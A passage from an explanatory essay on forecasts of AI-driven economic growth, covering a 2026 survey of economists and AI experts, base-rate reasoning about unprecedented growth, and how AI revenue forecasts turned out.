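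Even if AI could do every job, people might still prefer a human nurse, teacher or musician. Such jobs would limit growth just as tasks that can't be automated do, except that technical progress couldn't remove the limit. If spending on human work made up half of the economy and grew 1% a year while the rest grew 30%, total growth would be about 15%. If human work made up 90%, growth would be about 4%.

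Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that people who raise this objection underestimate how flexible such AI would be. Price also matters, since most people buy factory-made furniture even if they admire the handmade kind. A preference for human work could hold growth near 4% only if customers kept spending nearly all their money on it while machine-made alternatives became much cheaper. That seems unlikely for most goods but easier to imagine for care and education.

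### The 2026 survey of economists and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago asked five groups what AI would do to the American economy. The groups were academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the public, and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and respondents took eight hours on average to complete it.

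Respondents forecast growth for three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It completes years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer and customer service agent, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can work in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenario describes what AI could do, so respondents had to judge how widely people would use it.

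The table combines the two groups of AI experts, as the study usually does. The growth figures are median forecasts of average yearly GDP growth in the rapid scenario.

| Group | Respondents | Average chance given to rapid scenario | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 14% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 16% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 13% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
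| Public | 401 | 18% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The median growth forecast for 2045–49 is 4.0% for economists and AI experts together, but a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more. Individual economists were also unsure, and their median 80% interval ran from 1% to 7%. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The researchers gave more weight to economists from under-represented regions and levels of experience, but they couldn't correct for any difference in views between those who answered and those who didn't.

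### Why similar abilities give 4% in one study and 15% in another

The rapid scenario describes more capable AI than the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, which has no advances in robotics, yet the economists' growth forecasts for it are much lower. Part of the gap arises because the survey asked for five-year averages, while the extreme scenario's 15% is for its final year alone. Its five-year average is about 8%, which is the fair figure to compare with the economists' 3.3%.

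The amount of AI use accounts for little of the remaining gap, and more of it comes from what happens during the hours when AI is used. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. In the extreme scenario, AI does or assists with 30% of all work.

If AI only assists people and makes them 35% more productive, the gain in the Anthropic Institute's modest scenario, growth rises to about 3.3% a year. The gain is 0.30 in logarithms, and applying it to an additional 21% of working hours raises output by about 6%. Spread over five years, that adds 1.25 percentage points a year to ordinary growth of 2%. The result matches the economists' median, though how many of them reasoned this way is unknown. The extreme scenario assumes a 123% gain and fully automates 90% of the work that AI touches, so machines also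 produce output on their own.

The economists' written reasons fit this reading. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, many expected AI's benefits to spread slowly and unevenly, as those of electricity, cars and personal computers did. Some pointed to work in which human labour would remain the bottleneck, and others expected shortages of energy, chips and data centres. One wrote that "power plants and robots need to be built first". In the extreme scenario, by contrast, capital expands quickly enough to equip all the new machine workers.

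Respondents also allowed for setbacks that the Anthropic Institute's model leaves out, such as trade wars, political unrest and catastrophes caused by AI. They also expected many people to stop working. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast was that the share of adults in the labour force would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. If labour still accounted for 70% of production, this would reduce growth by about a third of a percentage point a year. The reduction would be smaller if machines could do more of the work, so subtracting the full third of a point assumes that people remain essential.

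Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for the forecasts for 2045–49, because that period begins at least 15 years after the rapid scenario's AI arrives, and the economists expected AI to assist with 62% of working hours by then. Some respondents may have expected a burst of growth in the 2030s that would be over by 2045, which the forecasts wouldn't show because the survey didn't cover the 2030s or early 2040s. But the median economist also put the typical household's real income in 2050 at $100,000, only 24% above its 2023 level. A large burst of growth would fit that figure only if nearly all of the gains went to the rich.

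More likely, most of the economists did not expect machines to become a full substitute for labour, even with the abilities in the scenario. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs, the step that makes growth accelerate in Erdil and Besiroglu's equations. Some also doubted that American GDP would remain a meaningful measure in such a world.

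In the survey of economists and AI experts, differences between the rapid scenario and the slower ones account for only about 5% of the total variation in GDP forecasts for 2045–49. Disagreement between respondents about the same scenario accounts for 26%, and each respondent's own uncertainty makes up the rest. The 5% is low partly because respondents thought the rapid scenario improbable, so it had little weight in the total. Still, most of these experts' disagreement about growth would remain even if they learned that powerful AI was certain to arrive by 2030. These results are evidence against the view, which Cunningham had argued for elsewhere, that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

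Opinions on AI progress may also be changing faster than opinions on its economic effects. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the questions to a separate panel. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. But the median forecast for growth in 2045–49 under that scenario was only 4.0%, half a percentage point higher than in the main survey. The panels had different members, so the higher probability may not mean that economists changed their minds.

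## How much a missing precedent counts against a story

Some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever had. This base-rate argument is hard to dismiss when made carefully, though a careless version would rule out every new record.

### The argument at its strongest

If none of n comparable cases on record reached a certain growth rate, the next case has a 1 / (n + 2) chance of reaching it under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard starting estimate when nothing else is known. That is about 8% after ten cases, 1% after a hundred and 0.1% after a thousand.

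A story is no more probable than the least probable thing it requires. If four of its five requirements are almost certain and the fifth has a 1% chance, the story has at most a 1% chance. A story therefore can't be more probable than the growth rate it requires, however convincing its technology and politics are.

The World Bank's series contain roughly 10,000 yearly growth rates but far fewer independent cases, because neighbouring countries boom together and good years tend to follow one another. Still, those years include new technologies, reforms and commodity booms of many kinds, and no large economy grew 20% in any of them.

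In *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* (April 2025), Battelle used this reasoning to call OpenAI's forecast of its 2029 revenue "fantasy". Revenue would have to double every year for five years, from less than $4 billion in 2024. Battelle compared this with the best five-year periods he could think of at other technology companies. Google grew by more than 70% a year from 2003, Facebook by almost 50% a year from 2011, and Apple by 39% a year from 2003.

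Battelle picked the three cases because they were among the fastest, so they represent thousands of slower companies. They therefore support that word better than Laplace's rule suggests, since its 20% chance of an exception counts only the three.

### New records, reference classes and new causes

If past and future results come from the same unchanging process, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the next result after n others sets a record with probability 1 / (n + 1). The chance that at least one of the next m results sets a record is m / (n + m). For US growth, with 72 years of data from 1954 to 2025, the chance of a record is 1.4% next year and 12% within ten years.

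A story about whichever company leads is also more likely to come true than a story about one named company. If each of four rivals has an independent 10% chance of growing at a record pace, the chance that at least one does is 34%. Battelle was judging only OpenAI, and Anthropic later broke the record. OpenBrain in AI 2027 stands for the most successful of several developers.

Another difficulty is that the choice of reference class, the set of past cases from which the base rate comes, can determine the answer. In late 2025, OpenAI planned to grow its revenue from $13 billion to about $100 billion in three years. After s successes in n cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (s + 1) / (n + 2) for the next case. The table applies this rule to three classes a reader could have chosen at the time. The first row assumes a thousand cases for illustration, and the other two use the companies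 Epoch AI found.

| Reference class | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year histories of companies above $10 billion, growing tenfold | 0 of 1,000 | 0.1% |
| US companies that went from $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, doing it in three years | 0 of 7 | 11% |
| Companies that doubled in a year from above $10 billion, doubling again the next year | 1 of 3 | 40% |

Each class has a flaw. The thousand histories are mostly of mature companies that nobody expected to grow fast. The seven companies all reached $100 billion, so the class omits every company that stalled on the way. Three companies are too small a sample, and a second doubling would have completed only about two-thirds of the plan. A sensible class uses facts that were known beforehand and affect growth. A class based on size alone ignores that OpenAI's revenue was already tripling each year, which Epoch AI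 considered the strongest argument in its favour.

The most important reply is that past cases may lack the cause the story proposes. No earlier economy could manufacture workers, so their growth rates are weak evidence about an economy that can. A sceptic can answer that people have made similar claims about earlier inventions. Steam power, railways, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet were all new once, and none raised growth in a leading economy to 10% a year. But six such cases still give the next technology a chance of about one in eight, which is much higher than an estimate based on a thousand country-years. The six are also an imperfect comparison, because none could replace human labour in general.

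### Working through the probabilities

The reply about new causes is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose a story requires an AI capability and a growth rate. The probability of the growth rate is:

P(rate) = P(capability) × P(rate with capability) + P(no capability) × P(rate without capability)

If the capability has a 10% chance, and the rate has a 40% chance with it and a 0.1% chance without it, the overall probability of the rate is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 4.1%. The story includes both the capability and the rate, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4.0%.

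Only the 0.1% comes from the historical record, and it has little effect on the result. Tripling it to 0.3% would raise the probability of the rate from 4.1% to 4.3%, while doubling the 10% chance of the capability would raise it to 8.1%. A sceptic who wants to lower the 4% has to argue that the capability is less likely than 10%, or that growth would be slow even with it.

Someone who already doubts the capability can easily count the same doubt twice. The crudest version of this mistake is to multiply the 10% by the historical 0.1%, which gives 0.01%, a figure 400 times too low. The historical rate comes from a world without the capability, so it doesn't apply if the capability arrives.

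A reader can also count the missing precedent twice before multiplying any probabilities. Suppose the reader first gives the capability a 25% chance, then lowers this to 10% because the growth it could bring seems absurd. Multiplying by the 40% chance of that growth given the capability yields 4%, but the reader's original view implied 10%. The lack of such growth in the past is not evidence that the capability is hard to build. If the reader is worried that power stations take years to build, that worry should count only towards the 40%.

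The 40% figure still needs evidence, even if its cause is new. Past cases can provide some, because the story still involves firms, regulators and building sites, and their delays have slowed the spread of earlier technologies.

### Beating a record by a little or by a lot

A missing precedent should count for more when a story needs to beat the record by a wide margin. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve, and they can exceed earlier extremes by a lot. A simple example is the Pareto distribution. If a result beats the old record, the chance that it is at least k times the record is:

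k^(−α)

The tail index α measures how quickly values become rarer as they get larger, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. In the table below, k is the ratio from the earlier comparison of stories with the record. The last column is for an exponential distribution, which has a thinner tail, with the record at five times the average.

| Multiple of the record | Story that needs it | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | Thin tail |
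|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | – | 91% | 83% | 75% | 61% |
| 1.3 | AI 2027, revenue in 2027, judged in late 2026 | 77% | 59% | 46% | 22% |
| 1.7 | The same, judged in April 2025 | 59% | 35% | 20% | 3% |
| 2.5 | Situational Awareness, 30% growth for a decade | 40% | 16% | 6% | 0.06% |
| 10 | Plan A, world GDP | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

These percentages apply only if a record falls, so they must be multiplied by the chance that one does. If a record has a 12% chance of falling within ten years and α is 2, the chance of beating it by at least 10% is about 10%, and the chance of beating it at least tenfold is 0.12%. Both outcomes would be unprecedented, but the first is more than eighty times as likely as the second.

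The larger claim also depends much more on the assumed tail. As α goes from 1 to 3, the figure for beating a record by 10% falls only from 91% to 75%, while the figure for beating it tenfold falls from 10% to 0.1%. Nobody can estimate α precisely, because the estimate depends on the few most extreme cases. A new cause could also replace the distribution, and the table would then apply only if that cause did not occur.

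### How forecasts and objections about revenue turned out

AI company revenue provides a test of the base-rate argument, because several people committed themselves in writing before the results were in.

AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024 about the year ahead. Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, the survey's median forecast for the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was only $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

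Part of the error came from the survey form, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an August number for OpenAI. The total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated number explains roughly half of the miss. The other half came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold. The respondents didn't underestimate AI's impact in general, since they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem and only about 0.6% did.

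In May 2025, FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) gave a median forecast of $39 billion for OpenAI's revenue run rate by mid-2027, with an 80% interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. OpenAI passed that median about ten months early. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) reported a run rate above $40 billion in August 2026, two months after FutureSearch marked its forecast as superseded. The forecast was too low, but it wasn't badly overconfident, because the $50 billion OpenAI reached that autumn is still inside the interval.

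FutureSearch's estimate assumed that revenue growth would slow from tripling to about doubling each year, as base rates suggest. It forecast only $3.7 billion of revenue from agents by mid-2027 and assumed that companies would not yet be buying AI software engineers. By 2026, coding agents had become one of the main products customers paid for. FutureSearch had described this possibility in its optimistic scenario, so its error was giving too little weight to a new cause of growth.

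The objections to AI 2027 and to OpenAI's own forecast have fared worse so far, though neither disputed figure is due yet. Battelle called OpenAI's forecast of $129 billion in revenue in 2029 a "fantasy". It required revenue to double five times from $4 billion. Doubling every year would have brought revenue to $32 billion in 2027, but it will probably be about $35 billion in 2026. To reach the forecast from there, OpenAI needs to grow by 55% a year, which is slower than Nvidia grew in its best three years. Battelle also thought that OpenAI could reach the forecast only by selling advertising. According to Hindustan Times, advertising in ChatGPT has reached $3 billion a year, about 6% of the company's run rate, so nearly all the growth came from other products.

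*Comments on "AI 2027"*, which found $140 billion for 2027 implausible, made a second base-rate argument about funding. OpenAI's projected research budget for 2028 was $183 billion, more than all the venture capital invested in enterprise software worldwide in 2024. The paper concluded that OpenAI would never again raise as much as it just had, because investors want profits and OpenAI had none.

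The funding objection failed quickly. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September 2026, and with such large losses it must have got most of that from investors and lenders. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single private round, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026), and then $81 billion in its public share sale. The critic had compared the sums with ordinary venture capital, but other kinds of investors were willing to invest. The claim that OpenAI can't become profitable is still unresolved. One reader had replied to the critic that AI companies lose money only because they spend so much on research, and Anthropic's margins in 2026 are consistent with that.

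In October 2025, Epoch AI gave a milder verdict, saying OpenAI would "probably not" reach $100 billion in 2028. It also estimated the possible revenue directly, without relying on precedent. It took remote-compatible work to be 20% of a $110 trillion world economy. If current AI made that work 10% more productive and OpenAI captured a tenth of the gain, OpenAI could earn about $220 billion a year. This shows that the market could be large enough, but not that OpenAI would capture that share within three years.

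"Probably not" could mean a 30% chance, while "fantasy" suggests 1% or less. If a forecast comes true, a critic who gave it 30% was much less wrong than one who gave it 1%. Few of the critics gave numbers, so nobody can score them properly.

### The grading of AI 2027

AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 by comparing the pace of events with the pace in the story. A score of 1 means that events matched the story's pace, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. Revenue scored slightly above 1, with about $20 billion for OpenAI against a predicted $18 billion. Across all the categories of measurable predictions, it put progress at roughly 65% of the story's pace.

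Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives an overall score of 75%. Seven of them concern computing power, so the project preferred to average by category to keep computing from dominating the score. In August 2026 it raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

Company valuations lagged behind revenue. AI 2027 values the leading developer at $500 billion in June 2025, a level OpenAI reached only in October. The gap has since widened. AI 2027 has the leader at $2.5 trillion in 2026, while CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* puts Anthropic's market value at about $1.63 trillion on 3 December. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) counts more shares, which would make the company worth about $2.1 trillion at the same share price.

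Investors therefore value each dollar of revenue much less than in the story. In the story, OpenBrain is worth about 45 times its revenue run rate at the end of 2026, while Anthropic was worth 20 to 25 times its own. This may be because investors don't expect the explosive growth that follows in the story. They may also expect competition to hold down profits, so the valuation is only indirect evidence about AI progress.

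The grades show that revenue can exceed a story's predictions while AI capability falls short of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the story predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Customers evidently did not need AI systems as capable as the story's to spend as much as it predicted.

### Claims that are still open

By early December 2026, AI 2027's run rate of $55 billion for the end of the year looked likely to be reached, because Anthropic had reported one of $81 billion for October. The table lists other revenue and valuation claims for 2026–2028 and the growth still needed to meet each one. For the annual figures, it uses estimated 2026 revenue of $50 billion for Anthropic and $35 billion for OpenAI.

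| Claim | Due | Latest figure | Growth still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, leader worth $2.5 trillion | End of 2026 | $1.63 trillion | 53% in four weeks |
| OpenAI, run rate of $70 billion | End of 2026 | $50 billion | 40% in a month |
| AI 2027, run rate of $100 billion | Mid-2027 | $81 billion | 23% in eight months |
| Altman, $100 billion for OpenAI, if he meant a run rate | End of 2027 | $50 billion | 2× in 13 months |
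| AI 2027, annual revenue of $140 billion | 2027 | $50 billion | 2.8× in a year |
| OpenAI, annual revenue of $100 billion | 2028 | $35 billion | 1.7× a year for two years |
| Anthropic, annual revenue of $190–200 billion | 2028 | $50 billion | About 2× a year for two years |

The first two claims will almost certainly fail, and the third looks likely to succeed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) gives the 2028 target for Anthropic, which would require slightly faster growth than Nvidia managed over two years from a similar size.

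Insiders' revenue forecasts have been both too low and too high. Anthropic told investors that its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July 2026, and it reached about $65 billion. Before the share sale, investors had cut their forecasts for the end of the year to about $74 billion, a level Anthropic passed in October. OpenAI's internal outlook was too high by late November. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

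No claim about explosive GDP growth is due before the end of 2027.

### Forecasts of record growth that failed

Judging the base-rate argument by AI revenue alone would be unfair. People pay attention to AI forecasts partly because the industry grew so fast, and they more easily forget failed forecasts of record growth.

In 2001, the investor John Doerr predicted that the maker of the Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter, would reach $1 billion in sales faster than any company in history. Its inventor, Dean Kamen, expected the factory to make 10,000 a week by the end of 2002. By September 2006 the company had sold about 23,500, which at roughly $5,000 each comes to less than $120 million in almost five years. The scooter worked, but few people wanted it at that price.

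A failed forecast from the internet boom is more instructive because it started from a real trend. In the late 1990s, the telecommunications company WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that traffic had grown that fast for a while in 1995 and 1996, then slowed to doubling about once a year. Telecommunications companies laid far more cable than they needed, and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

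Doubling every year was still extraordinary growth, and the internet did transform the economy. The companies failed because they had built for twelvefold growth. AI developers face a similar risk. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About half falls due by the end of 2030. If revenue growth slowed to 20% a year, the company could still break older corporate records and struggle to pay what it owes.

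A sceptic who dismisses every forecast of record growth will be right most of the time. The exceptions matter if the forecasts that come true have something in common that was visible in advance, such as several years of rapid growth that had not yet slowed. OpenAI and Anthropic had such a record in 2025, whereas the Segway had no sales when its forecast was made. WorldCom's forecast was also based on rapid growth, but that growth rate was already out of date when the company quoted it.

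### Why success on revenue doesn't carry over to GDP

Companies break records more often than countries do, partly because thousands of large companies report revenue each year and any of them can set a record, while there are only a few large economies. Some of those economies' records are very old, such as the American one from 1942.

AI revenue can also set records without a visible effect on GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic added about $100 billion to their combined run rate in the first ten months of 2026, equal to 0.3% of US GDP. Such growth fits an economy growing 2% a year almost as well as one about to grow 15%, so it is weak evidence for either.

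Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that US GDP will grow 15% in some year by 2030. If the revenue growth of 2026 was twice as likely in a world heading for that outcome as in one that wasn't, the chance rises to about 9.5%. If it was equally likely in both, the chance stays at 5%. Revenue growth is therefore weak evidence for the GDP claim unless one can explain why slower-growing economies would rarely produce it.

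The earlier probability example shows that the same limit applies to evidence about the AI capabilities in a story. If the growth rate had had only a 0.1% chance of occurring without the capability, seeing that rate would have raised the chance of the capability from 10% to 98%. But in 2026 revenue grew at a record pace even though AI was still behind AI 2027's schedule, so the rate was clearly possible without the story's later capabilities. If its chance without them was 20%, seeing it raises the chance of the capability from 10% to only 18%.

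Explosive GDP growth also needs widespread automation and very fast construction, and none of the revenue forecasts tested either.

### A rule for weighing a missing precedent

How much a missing precedent counts against a story depends most on whether the past cases contained the cause the story relies on, and then on the number of comparable cases and how far the story exceeds the record. The table combines these factors into three grades. Its last row gives a rough range for the chance of reaching the growth rate if the story's capability arrives, with boundaries set by judgement rather than calculated.

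| | Decisive | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Past cases had the same cause | The cause is new, but old limits remain | The cause is new and growth near this rate has already begun |
| Comparable cases | Many and varied | Some | Few |
| Ratio to the record | Above 3 | 1.5 to 3 | Below 1.5 |
| Chance of the rate, given the capability | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | Above 50% |

If the rows point to different columns, the row for the cause should take priority unless the ratio is extreme. A story in which tax cuts and better schools make the US economy grow 20% a year belongs in the first column, because many countries have tried both. Any forecast that breaks an accounting limit also belongs there, such as one in which a company's revenue grows larger than the world economy.

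Aschenbrenner's 30% a year belongs in the middle column if it lasts a decade. The cause is new, but construction, regulation and slow adoption would still limit growth, and the ratio is 2.5. Growth of 15% a year throughout the 2030s also belongs in the middle column. AI 2027's revenue figure for 2027 belongs in the last column, because its ratio is about 1.3 and the combined revenue of the two largest developers has already grown that fast from a similar base.

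The missing precedent counts most against Plan A. Its cause is new, but its ratio is about 10, and the whole world has to grow at that pace. The missing precedent is close to decisive unless Plan A explains how each old limit on growth disappears, from mining and electricity to the time people take to change how they work.

After grading the objection, a reader can estimate the story's probability by multiplying the chance of the capability by the chance of the rate, and should do this only once. If the capability has a 10% chance, the story's probability is more than 5% with a weak objection, 0.5% to 5% with a moderate one, and less than 0.5% with a decisive one.
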